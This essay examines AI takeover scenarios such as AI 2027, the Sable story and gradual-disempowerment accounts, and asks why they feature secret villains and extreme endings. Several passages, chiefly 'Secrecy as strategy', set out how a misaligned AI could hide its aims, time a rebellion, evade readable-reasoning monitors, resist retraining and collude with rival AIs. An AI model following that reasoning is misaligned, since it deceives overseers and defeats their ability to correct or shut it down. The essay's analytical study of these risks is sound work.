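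Events have favored Lee on that number. The original *AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its new scenario puts two American competitors only a month behind. The smaller lead makes it harder for one AI to be the sole protagonist, though the rival AIs needn't side with people. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* have different goals and still bargain with each other at humanity's expense.

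Lee also doubted that companies would build broadly agentic AI. Branwen had argued in 2016 that AIs that act for themselves would outcompete those that only advise, because waiting for human approval is slow. Lee thought people could delegate tactics and keep control of strategy, as a passenger picks the destination and a self-driving car steers. He pointed out that the powerful systems of 2024 had no long-term plans, and that ChatGPT started fresh with every conversation. He expected AI scientists to be chatbots that help a human researcher, who would have the final say over experiments.

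This part of his article has dated quickly. By late 2026, leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the leading labs' research. Lee did foresee that AI might write 80% or more of the code for new models within a few years, and AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. People still direct much of the work, as he expected. An AI that can work for days doesn't necessarily have a secret aim, but writers no longer have to invent its ability to plan.

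The small cast is partly a convenience, but secrecy can also make it realistic. In *AI 2027*, few people know what Agent-4 can do, and the company has only about ten researchers inside the secret project studying whether it shares their goals. Two different votes on a ten-member committee would have led to the story's other ending. Sable's plot shrinks the cast by killing AI researchers. Many are in San Francisco for a conference when the disease begins to spread there, so they die in disproportionate numbers. The Spectator's reviewer remarks in *The end is nigh* that the first people Sable targets are AI researchers, "of course".

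### Secrecy as strategy

A misaligned AI would have reason to hide outside films too, because if it rebels early it will probably fail, while its overseers can still retrain it or switch it off. If it behaves well, people may trust it with more responsibility, and it can act later from a stronger position. Yudkowsky and Soares make the underlying point in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page on their book's website, that the AI needs no bad temper for this, only preferences that a takeover would satisfy better and enough intelligence to notice.

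An AI that waits to rebel risks discovery. Suppose it would have a 30% chance of success if it rebelled today and a 90% chance in a year, provided nobody had discovered it by then. Waiting is the better choice if the risk of discovery during that year is below two-thirds, because a one-third chance of staying hidden, multiplied by 90%, gives 30%.

The AIs in the three stories make this comparison under different conditions. After escaping, Clippy considers lying low and recognizes that waiting would improve its odds if nobody has noticed it. But it is a single copy on somebody else's computer, and one alert administrator could shut it down, so it chooses to act quickly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027 but holds off because people could still shut it down. The joint successor waits even longer, since each year of good behavior gives it more power and gives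 people less reason to suspect it. Their different timing follows from their circumstances, which is some evidence that the writers were reasoning about strategy as well as following a convention.

This defense of the secret beat holds only if the AI can hide its intentions from people who are checking. In both the Sable story and *AI 2027*, the AI thinks in a form that people can't easily read. AI Futures Project acknowledges that an AI that reasoned mostly in honest, readable English would be much easier to catch, making the story "importantly different and more optimistic". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a new model has the wrong goals but can't plot because its overseers can read its thoughts.

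AI in Context changed this part of the Sable story for a 40-minute video, where Sable reasons in the same units of text that current models use and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind. The producers wanted to simplify the plot and stay closer to existing AI, and they concluded that a dangerous scenario might not need a major technical breakthrough. Their version shows that the plot still works with different technology, but it doesn't show that a real AI could keep such a secret.

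An AI with a reason to hide also has a reason to plan and to acquire money, computers and influence, which help with almost any aim. Its secrecy partly explains why the defenders are late, since people can't respond to a threat they don't know about. The dramatic strike is less certain, because an AI that already runs the factories and advises every government may not need one. In *AI 2027*, people have lost control long before anyone dies.

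The same reasoning doesn't determine whether the AI escapes. Clippy and Sable escape while Agent-4 stays, and each has a sensible reason. It also doesn't explain why there should be only one AI, since several could hide at once, or why a handful of people should decide everything.

An AI that is good at hiding should seldom leave clues, which makes near-discovery less plausible. AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, the misaligned AI in its scenario *AI 2027*. But without the clues there would be no memo, leak or vote, and the human characters would have little to do. Such details make the complete story less likely, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued about *AI 2027*. They don't make takeover less likely if it could also happen without them.

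Yudkowsky and Soares say they shaped parts of Sable's story for readers. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they could have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence, without the heist. They consider that entirely plausible as a forecast, but thought such speed would feel less plausible in fiction. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that they made the company fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. They didn't make Galvanic as careful as they could have, partly because they expect real companies to blunder more and partly because a story about very cautious people, whom only a much smarter AI could outwit, would have been harder to write.

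## Why do the stories need a villain?

Clippy, Sable, Agent-4 and U3 each give readers one character to follow. A name lets a story treat even hundreds of thousands of copies of a program as one character, since nobody could narrate what every copy is doing. A goal lets readers guess what the character will try next. A viewpoint lets the narrator reveal plans that the human characters can't see, and much of the suspense comes from readers knowing more than the humans do. Readers also learn about the character from its choices. When Sable proves the Riemann hypothesis and keeps quiet about it, they learn what it wants and how patient it is.

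Suppose 10,000 companies let software choose their suppliers because the software is cheap and usually right. The harm comes only from all the decisions together, and no single one is wrong or interesting. A writer could make one purchasing manager the heroine and have her refuse to use the software, but her company would lose business to a rival and the economy would end up in the same place. Her refusal would make a poor scene because it doesn't change the outcome, which is what the scenario is meant to show.

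Critch built a theory around this feature in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people take the lead, or if one person gets distracted and has to catch up. Critch thinks competition between companies could push humans aside in the same way, and he wants researchers to look beyond the default "cast" of agents in their narratives about the future.

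Drama usually needs a character whose choices change the ending. In a structural scenario, the outcome doesn't depend on anyone in particular, which makes it hard to dramatize as well as hard to prevent.

### Do people see an agent behind every harm?

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described it in terms of geometry, and nearly all the others told a story about people. When Heider and Simmel asked a second group what kind of person the large triangle was, most described a bully.

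Later work supports the finding but also limits it. In 2000, Ami Klin showed the same film to 60 people and found that autistic viewers picked out only about a quarter of the social elements in the story. The same year, Fulvia Castelli and colleagues found that adults said much less about intentions when shapes drifted at random than when one seemed to coax or trick another. Heider and Simmel's film looked like a chase and a fight because they animated it that way, whereas a slow fall in labor's share of income looks more like random drift.

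Kurt Gray and his colleagues propose that people understand wrongdoing as involving both an agent who does harm and a victim who suffers it, and that people who see only one tend to infer the other. They call this *dyadic completion*. In an experiment that Gray and Daniel Wegner described in 2010, participants read about a flood that struck a family picnicking in a valley. The flood either drowned the family or only ruined their lunch, and a dam worker either had or hadn't caused it. Participants gave God a larger role when the family died and no human was to blame than in the other versions.

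Carey Morewedge (2009) found a similar pattern outside religion. His participants played a bargaining game and guessed whether their partner was a person or a computer. They guessed "person" more often after an unusually bad offer than after an unusually good one. In gambling games, they were also more likely to suspect that someone had influenced a loss than a win, even though they knew the two were equally likely.

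These experiments suggest that people tend to blame an agent when something bad happens and one is available. They don't show that readers need one to follow a story. Many of Gray and Wegner's participants presumably believed in God already, and Morewedge offered his participants a human suspect. Some of the best-known work on dyadic completion also tests the reverse inference, from a wrong to a victim. Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) found that people who had to answer quickly saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs.

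Yochanan Bigman, Gray and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies in which either a person or an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring. The algorithm provoked less outrage, mainly because participants were less inclined to think it was prejudiced. So people don't automatically see a harmful AI as a villain, which gives writers a reason to make it one, since harm without a motive leaves readers calmer. Hiring discrimination is very different from catastrophe, though, so the effect might not carry over.

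### Three stories without a plotter

Christiano opens *What failure looks like* by setting aside the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Part 1 is about institutions rather than characters. Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Investors try to use their profits to change the world and end up surrounded by advisers who convince them they have succeeded. Some countries slow down and fall behind. The story has no climax, and Christiano warns that "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

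The essay's most filmable scene is in part 2, where AIs do seek influence. Military leaders issue an order, and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders panic, but their response depends on the same machinery.

Critch tells the Production Web story several times with different details. In the first version, software replaces managers before engineers. In the second, engineers go first, and Critch marks the changed words to show how little else has to change. In the third, banks automate instead of falling behind and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they can't do it without a civil war. Humanity dies out in every version, which supports Critch's case that the details don't matter.

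Critch's fast version reads more like a thriller, and as he adds detail, his process turns into characters with plans. Automated trading organizations learn to run news sites, leak secrets and strike deals with almost every large company. One of them builds free solar-powered houses, as many as 100,000 a day, and homeowners who might object receive cars and yachts. Armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Finally, three of the organizations divide up the Earth.

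Kulveit and colleagues hardly tell a story. They lay out six claims and apply them to the economy, culture and the state. In their most concrete scene, set in the present, someone buys a coffee that farmers, logistics workers and baristas have provided mostly out of self-interest. For the future, they describe pressures rather than events. For example, people stop training for work that AI may soon do, which makes replacing them more attractive. Even Kulveit and colleagues find a world in which individual people no longer guide most economic activity "almost hard to picture".

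### What readers found missing

One reviewer, posting under *What failure looks like*, agreed with other commenters that it is "light on concrete details" but found even the abstract stories more compelling than most accounts of the future. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found part 1 "more confusing and nebulous than part 2". The comparison is useful because the two parts have the same author and style, but only part 2 has AIs that seek power. Still, this is one reader's opinion, and another reviewer had trouble with part 2. They felt they understood it only later, as the familiar plot of an AI that behaves well until it can rebel, but spread across many systems.

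Clarke's main complaint was that part 1 didn't explain why people couldn't reverse the trend or how bad the resulting world would be, not that he couldn't picture it. A villain answers the first question immediately, because it stops anyone who tries to reverse the trend. Without a villain, the writer has to explain separately why each possible remedy fails.

Clarke gives five reasons why a harmful shift to AI could be hard to reverse. Anyone who gives up AI alone falls behind competitors. Influential people who profit from AI resist regulation. For a long time, it is unclear whether the change is bad, since most people are getting richer. Society comes to depend on the systems, and eventually the systems themselves oppose attempts to fix them. Only the last reason involves anything like a villain. One of Clarke's historical precedents is the colonization of New Zealand, where each Māori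 chief needed guns because the others had them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first. But even this precedent came to have a villain, because the British later turned to manipulation and confiscation.

Others looked for an enemy in the essay. *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020), which summarizes the essay and its comments, relabeled part 2 "Failure by enemy action". Commenters objected that the phrase suggested human attackers, or an AI that hated people. One preferred Christiano's own term, "influence-seeking". The summary's author agreed that the label could mislead but still found it "helpfully concrete".

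Christiano also used a human metaphor in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He described handing the world's work to 100 billion "employees" who would not want humans to take it back, then immediately worried that "employee" might be a weird or politically loaded metaphor.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) describes a year and a half of conversations about the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, on which he was lead author. When told that people might lose economic power, listeners replied that the state would redistribute wealth, and when told that the state might stop needing its citizens, they appealed to culture or democratic institutions. Others "flinched" toward more familiar AI risks, or decided that they were hearing Christiano's story about influence-seeking again. Kulveit calls this account subjective, and he is defending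 his own paper, but the last reaction is what we would expect if readers find it easier to remember a danger that has an agent in it.

Some critics understood the argument but thought it was missing a step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asks why the dozens of people who control the leading countries and AI companies would lose power too, since truthful and obedient AIs would warn them that they were heading for disaster. The essay complains that the paper it discusses isn't concrete enough about this, but more vivid detail would help only if it explained how these people would lose power. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) likewise questions whether part 1 is likely enough to worry about. These complaints favor the plausibility explanation, because a writer may avoid a plot when one of its steps doesn't work.

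*Why do we need social singularity?* makes the sociological criticism that gradual scenarios lack heroes as well as villains. In these scenarios, society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and feedback always makes matters worse, although strikes, political movements and backlash could redirect events. This is a fair criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depicts little conflict but does argue that resistance would be hard to coordinate. The criticism applies less well to Christiano and Critch, who include opposition and explain why it fails.

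Specialists could take a story without a villain seriously, even if some found it hard to follow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy to have a good paper on a danger he had been trying to explain "with little success". A version of the paper appeared as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference, and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote it, presented the argument in a long podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. The researchers surveyed in 2020 also considered part 1 of Christiano's essay about as likely as the superintelligence scenario.

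### Climate change and the financial crisis

Stories without a villain can succeed with large audiences. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's film about climate change caused by emissions from billions of everyday activities, won an Academy Award. *The Big Short* (2015), about the 2008 financial crisis that borrowers, lenders, rating agencies and investors produced together, won another and earned more than $130 million.

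Both films still give the audience someone to follow: Gore in the first, and in the second a few investors who see the crash coming and bet on it. Their choices neither cause nor prevent the disaster, but they give the plot goals, suspense and a viewpoint. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) kept a diffuse cause but gave up the slow pace, with a new ice age arriving in days. This literature also has villains. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) tells part of the climate story through a handful of scientists who cast doubt on the evidence.

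These examples suggest that a popular story needs a character to follow, but that character needn't be the culprit. A structural takeover story could follow a regulator who reads reassuring reports for twenty years, or an investor who slowly realizes his advisers are managing him. The comparison isn't perfect, because viewers of *The Big Short* already knew the crash had happened, and many had lost money in it. An author writing about AI has to make the disaster believable as well as interesting.

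Stories about AI risk may not need a villain, since job losses and opaque automated decisions can happen without a scheming machine. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) says malign superintelligence was the dominant story about AI risk for years, but that people have more recently begun to see these two problems as the more immediate threats.

### When the AI really is an agent

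Lee, the journalist who compared doom scenarios to Hollywood plots, suspects that they wrongly assume advanced AI will have human traits such as greed and ambition. In Understanding AI, he argues that people expect these traits because, until recently, every intelligent being they knew was human. He makes the same criticism of scenarios with billions of AIs.

The reply is that Heider and Simmel's triangle had no goals, whereas an agentic AI does, and describing those goals is a good way to predict what it will do. A writer who gives the AI a goal is therefore reporting a feature of the machine, and leaving the goal out would distort the account.

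This reply justifies giving an AI a will, but not malice, vanity or a grudge. It also doesn't justify giving a whole economy a single will. Critch notes that one could define "agent" broadly enough to include his competitive processes, but he advises against it because it would confuse more than it would help.

It also doesn't show whether the agent is to blame. The AIs in part 1 of Christiano's essay are agents too, but they do the jobs people gave them. An accurate story about them would have millions of agents and no villain. Sable and Agent-4 are villains because they also have hidden aims of their own. Readers' taste for villains isn't evidence about whether real systems will develop such aims, which is a question about machine learning.

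## Why do the stories end in extinction or utopia?

A story with a villain can end when the villain wins or loses. Sable's story ends when Sable has killed everyone, and it would also have ended if somebody had destroyed every copy of Sable. Real struggles for power often stall, start again or leave both sides weaker, but takeover stories seldom end that way.

### What an ending does for a plot

In *The Sense of an Ending*, the literary critic Frank Kermode (1967) used a ticking clock to explain plot. The clock repeats the same sound, but people hear "tick-tock" and treat the second sound as an end. He cited experiments in which listeners could accurately reproduce the interval between tick and tock, but not the interval between tock and the next tick, even when it was constant. Kermode took tick-tock as a model of plot because expecting an end gives shape to the time before it. A thousand-page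 novel has to keep up that expectation, or it becomes one event after another.

Kermode thought people want history to have the shape of a story. They live in the middle of it, so they imagine an end that gives their own time meaning. Some medieval Christians expected the world to end in the year 1000. When it didn't, others suggested counting from the death of Jesus instead of his birth, which moved the date to 1033.

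An ending in extinction or utopia makes earlier events matter more because nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. In *AI 2027*, ten people vote on whether to keep using a piece of software, a normally dull event that is gripping because humanity's survival turns out to depend on it. The vote would matter much less if a new committee reversed the decision a year later, or if the story stopped while everyone was still arguing.

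Kermode's evidence came mostly from literature and religion, and he did not measure what readers prefer. In its review, The Spectator (1967) asked whether he had gone too far in inferring a general need for beginnings, middles and ends from a desire for apocalypse. Kermode also pointed out that popular stories keep closest to the conventions, while more ambitious novels depart from them. Albert Camus's *The Plague* continues after the epidemic ends, and its narrator remarks on how easily happy cities ignore the bacillus.

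A forecast can also be popular without an ending. Kokotajlo meant his 2021 scenario to continue past the point where AI matched human abilities, but he says he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. It still became his most popular blog post. He considered the work unfinished, though, and returned to it with *AI 2027*.

These are some of the endings that takeover stories seldom develop at length:

- *Stalemate*: Rival AIs, companies or governments hold one another in check for decades, and nobody wins.
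- *Partial loss of control*: AI systems run finance and defense as they please, while people still decide most other things.
- *Reversal*: AI systems take control and people later get it back, perhaps because the AIs fall out with one another.
- *Long muddle*: Accidents lead to new rules, which work until the next accident, and no single event settles anything.
- *Recovery*: A disaster kills a large part of humanity, and the survivors rebuild and use AI differently.

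Such outcomes do appear in other kinds of text. CFG wrote ten endings for its planning scenarios. In most of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected, people eventually contain the harm, but those scenarios mainly describe accidents and attacks rather than takeovers.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

By 2029 in the race ending, people know they are obsolete. They live on a luxurious basic income, their leaders lead in name only, and they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. The story could have stopped there, with humanity powerless, comfortable and alive. Instead, Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then finds the remaining humans in its way. It infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Robots scan the victims' brains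 for study or possible revival, so the extinction might not be final.

In the slowdown ending, the company replaces Agent-4 with a series of AIs, starting with one whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028, it has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that does what its overseers want. China's leading AI is misaligned and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest. Around 2030, a bloodless coup topples the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control. Diseases and poverty disappear, and people settle the solar system.

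In this seemingly utopian ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs. AI Futures Project considers it plausible that the committee gives up this power, but also that it keeps it, which it could probably do indefinitely. The project later summarized the two outcomes predicted in *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". On that reading, both endings are permanent and neither is a utopia.

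The AI Futures Project team wrote the slowdown ending second and says in a footnote that it was harder to write, because they were aiming for a good result from a difficult starting point. Steering a plot toward a chosen ending is harder than following events wherever they lead, but the difficulty may also mean that good outcomes are rare once an AI like Agent-4 exists.

The team doesn't recommend the slowdown ending either. It depends on luck, optimistic assumptions about alignment, and virtuous people winning power struggles. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* goes further, calling the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and saying the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles."

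### The ending they gave up on

After *AI 2027* came out, a reader asked for a good ending based on actions the team would recommend. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had tried to write one. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find clear evidence of misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause work on smarter-than-human AI and enforce it by controlling computing power. Researchers then take as long as they need to solve alignment, perhaps one year, perhaps twenty or more. Many parties share control of the project, and much of humanity has a say in what the final AI should value. But the author wrote that it was "hard to write this out in a way that felt realistic".

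The team had already worked out many of the details of an agreement. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international regulator in December 2027. AI Futures Project describes several ways to check that neither side is cheating, such as inspecting switched-off chips or fitting chips with monitoring devices, and judges that the main obstacle is political. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, so there is no treaty until the following July, after the two countries' AIs have negotiated one. In the abandoned version, people would have had to reach the agreement themselves, and the team apparently couldn't find a convincing reason why they would.

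The reader suggested that large political changes always sound unrealistic in advance. Anyone who had predicted that European powers would accept their colonies' independence, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave, would have been laughed at. These examples show that a likely, or at least possible, event can feel wrong in a story. But they were chosen because the changes happened. Many people also hoped for a world government after 1945, and none was formed.

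### *AI 2040*: a treaty after all

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026, after working mostly on it for a year. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Each lets the other inspect the data centers where it keeps its AI chips, and companies publish their research so that others can catch up. AI then advances under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when the two countries pause AI at roughly the level of the best human experts. They use these AIs to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

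Society changes dramatically during the delay. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. People live on a dividend from the AI economy, and old political factions collapse as new ones form. These changes would give a writer plenty of conflict without a villain or an extinction.

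*AI 2040* closely resembles the ending the team had abandoned. People negotiate the treaty and enforce it through control over computing power, and researchers get years to solve alignment. Writing the scenario took about a year and more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. Few writers could put that much work into one scenario. Larsen says nobody has publicly turned any other plan for managing the arrival of superintelligence into a scenario of nearly the same depth. Treaty stories may therefore be scarce partly because they take so much work to write.

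But the team also made the problem easier. The abandoned ending began after two projects had built badly misaligned AIs, whereas the agreement in *AI 2040* comes earlier and leaves more time. More importantly, AI Futures Project calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. The team could therefore assume America's good judgment, which a forecast would have had to explain.

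Zvi records the objection that unlikely things happen in the scenario. This would be a serious fault in a forecast, but a recommendation can be worth making even if people will probably ignore it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more damaging criticism, that the agreement has no decision procedures. If so, the treaty story is incomplete, because the team has shown how two governments could check on each other but not how they would settle a dispute.

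The team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo adds that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, so the chance of getting such a plan and avoiding catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. By these estimates a negotiated delay is unlikely, but it would still appear in one to four of every 20 scenarios written in proportion to the odds. *AI 2027* had no ending in which people negotiated such a deal.

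Even *AI 2040* shows signs of the pull toward a decisive ending. In its launch announcement, AI Futures Project said it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions "like doom or utopia", yet the story ends with superintelligence and a flourishing future. Around 2040, people give trustworthy AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and the AIs start building superintelligence soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that long.

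The plan could also supply the plot for a reversal story. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed after several years, countries would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. In that case, he wants them to destroy the data centers built since the agreement, so that everyone returns to roughly where they started. In the main story, the deal holds, so no data centers have to be destroyed.

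### The case for two peaks

Perhaps writers neglect the middle because the future is unlikely to stay there. Outcomes are *two-peaked* if nearly all the probability lies close to one of two extremes, here people keeping control of the future or losing it entirely. In 2021, a commenter complained that Martin and Clarke's focus on disasters hid a continuum from takeover to peaceful cooperation. Martin accepted that the boundaries were blurry but thought the outcomes were probably "pretty bimodal". People would either keep control or "lose more and more of it as time goes on".

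The argument starts from the fact that power helps its holder get more power. An AI system that controls some factories can use the proceeds to gain control of others, and a system that advises a government can recommend giving AI more authority. If people can't stop this process while they are strong, they have less chance of stopping it later, so partial loss of control leads to total loss.

Recovery also requires people to notice the problem in time. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo stresses that an AI's hidden aims may become obvious only when it is too late. Engineers improve most technologies by learning from accidents, but with AI the first unmistakable accident could be the takeover itself. To reverse it, people would have to outwit something more capable than they are.

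Power might also become much harder to lose. Dictators today depend on soldiers who can refuse orders and subordinates who can betray them. AI Futures Project points out that a ruler with loyal AIs could replace both, and could have each generation of AIs make the next one equally loyal. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs use a similar method to bind themselves to a treaty. They design an AI, Consensus-1, to put the treaty above any later order or attempt at retraining, and they design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Once most of the world's AI chips are of this type, anyone who wants to break the treaty would first have to win a civil war.

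A peaceful stalemate may not last either. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties survived for a few decades and the nuclear agreement with Iran for barely two years. If AI agreements last no longer, a deal that only postpones the problem will eventually end and the race will resume. Plan A therefore uses the delay to solve alignment instead of trying to extend it forever. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, which makes catastrophe the only likely ending unless people stop.

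These arguments are strongest for a single AI far more capable than everyone else. With many AIs of similar strength, Clarke and Martin found it hard to say whether one would tend to pull ahead or the others would hold it back. The commenter who questioned Martin said people had feared that Standard Oil, IBM and other companies would end up owning everything, but competition usually prevented it. Martin replied that AIs that seek power give us a specific reason to expect a different result this time. But he allowed that a world of many AIs might stay good indefinitely if people could keep correcting AI behavior with small fixes. He didn't count that as a takeover, so a collection of takeover stories would leave it out.

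An outcome can also be permanent without being extreme. A ruling committee could keep its power forever and treat people well, badly or indifferently. The survivors in Clymer's story live permanently under AI rule, and some of them learn to be happy. Lock-in would explain why a story reaches a state that nobody can change, but not why that state is either death for everyone or close to paradise.

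Even if outcomes cluster at two extremes in the long run, a story needn't reach either by its last page. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that people lose control for good and a 5% chance that they secure it for good. The chance that neither has happened is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, after five years, 35% after ten, and 0.5% after fifty. Nearly every future would eventually be settled, as Martin expected, but a five-year scenario would more often than not end before either had happened.

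Faster progress changes this result. If the combined chance were 50% a year, only about 3% of futures would still be unsettled after five years. *AI 2027* covers roughly that length of time and forecasts that AI will go from helping researchers to outperforming every human within about a year. Decisive endings are consistent with that forecast. Writers who expect the transition to take decades have less reason to give their stories a decisive ending by 2030.

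## What do the scenarios take from science fiction?

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", ends much as Sable's story does. A factory sells workers made of artificial flesh all over the world, one of its scientists makes them more like people, and they rise up and kill every human except one. The created servant that rebels was a stock character before anyone had built a computer. In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, the novelist John Scalzi traces the AIs of film to the monsters of literature and fable. He calls the Terminator a golem, after the clay servant of Jewish legend, and compares the machines in *The Matrix* to vampires.

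The story of a computer that seizes command comes from the Cold War. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two start to communicate in a language their makers can't understand. When the governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The computers then join forces and take charge of humanity, supposedly for its own good.

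HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship and has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. After HAL appears to make a mistake, they discuss disconnecting it, and HAL kills everyone on board except one astronaut. HAL stays polite throughout, which, according to Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), shocked audiences used to robots that were stronger than they were smart. In the sequel, HAL's creator blames the people who ordered it to lie.

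In *Ex Machina* (2014), the captive is Ava, a robot locked in her inventor's house. A young programmer comes to test her, and she convinces him that she cares for him. He helps her escape, and she leaves him locked inside.

All these conventions have counterparts in the scenarios. Agent-5 is a servant that betrays its employers. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* join forces, as Colossus and Guardian do in the 1970 film. Agent-4 hides its aims from people who could shut it down, and HAL reacts to the same threat. Sable befriends lonely people and uses them, as Ava does. But two stories can be alike without one being the source of the other. Two AIs that could badly damage each other have a reason to bargain, so a writer could think of an alliance between them without having seen the film.

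### What the screen leaves out

Christopher Noessel, a designer then at IBM, compared screen AI with the concerns of experts in *Untold AI*, a 2018 series on his blog Sci-fi Interfaces. He listed about 120 films, series and episodes and tagged each with the lessons about real AI that a viewer could reasonably draw. For example, if every AI in a story is evil, the lesson is to steer clear of AI. He then listed the recommendations in a handful of expert manifestos and books and matched them to the lessons. He found 22 recommendations reflected on screen and 27 absent.

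These are some of the absent ones, as Sci-fi Interfaces lists them:

- An AI should show how confident it is in its decisions and explain its reasoning.
- Anyone subject to an AI's decision should be able to object and have a human review it.
- Developers should build superintelligences that balance one another.
- Societies should manage the upheaval that AI causes in labor markets and share the benefits fairly.
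- Researchers should find new ways to measure AI's abilities and effects, so that they notice dangerous trends.
- AI must be reliable. The AIs on screen nearly always work, so viewers don't see the harm that an unreliable one can do.

The scenarios also rarely cover some of these gaps. One is superintelligences that balance one another, which would make a multipolar world. Another is the labor market, which is central to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Noessel explains the gaps mostly by what works on film. Building an AI is slow and repetitive, so films show it in a montage at most. A story about monitoring needs a lot of exposition because it has to explain the AI first and then the monitor. He also blames a loop in which producers approve whatever they think audiences will accept, and audiences learn about AI from what producers approve. These informed guesses favor the selection explanation,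 but only for films.

Noessel admits several weaknesses. He used loose definitions of AI and reduced decades of *Doctor Who* to one line. He counted each film in a franchise separately, so the *Terminator*, *Transformers* and *Star Wars* films make up 16 of his entries. He also assigned the tags by his own judgment, and most of the list is American. A more basic problem is that a recommendation such as "We must fund AI research" isn't a plot. It may be good advice, but its absence from films isn't evidence of neglected dangers.

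Scenario writers can also go beyond what films have covered. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on AI reasoning that people can understand, which is on Noessel's list of subjects missing from films.

Lessons that appear on screen but match no expert concern may be more useful for detecting borrowing. Similarly, scholars who compare manuscripts look for shared mistakes because two scribes seldom invent the same error independently. Noessel found 12 of these screen lessons. In the stories that teach them, according to Sci-fi Interfaces, AI is simply evil, suddenly becomes sentient for no good reason, longs to be human, or learns to value life by watching people. About 74% of the AIs in his survey are robots. Clippy, Sable, Agent-4 and U3 share few of these traits. None is evil from the start, wants to be human or has a robot body as its main form. Clippy's sudden awakening is the closest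 match.

This is only weak evidence against wholesale copying, because a writer who knows that readers laugh at killer robots will leave them out and may keep the rest of the plot.

### What people can imagine

Films might also influence people who don't believe them. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who weren't studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a bad future with AI and robots, and a good one, however unlikely. They also asked separately what the students expected to happen.

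The students found bad futures easy to describe. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt its influence. The students described good futures briefly and vaguely, as much like the present but with better healthcare, safer countries and robots to do the dishes.

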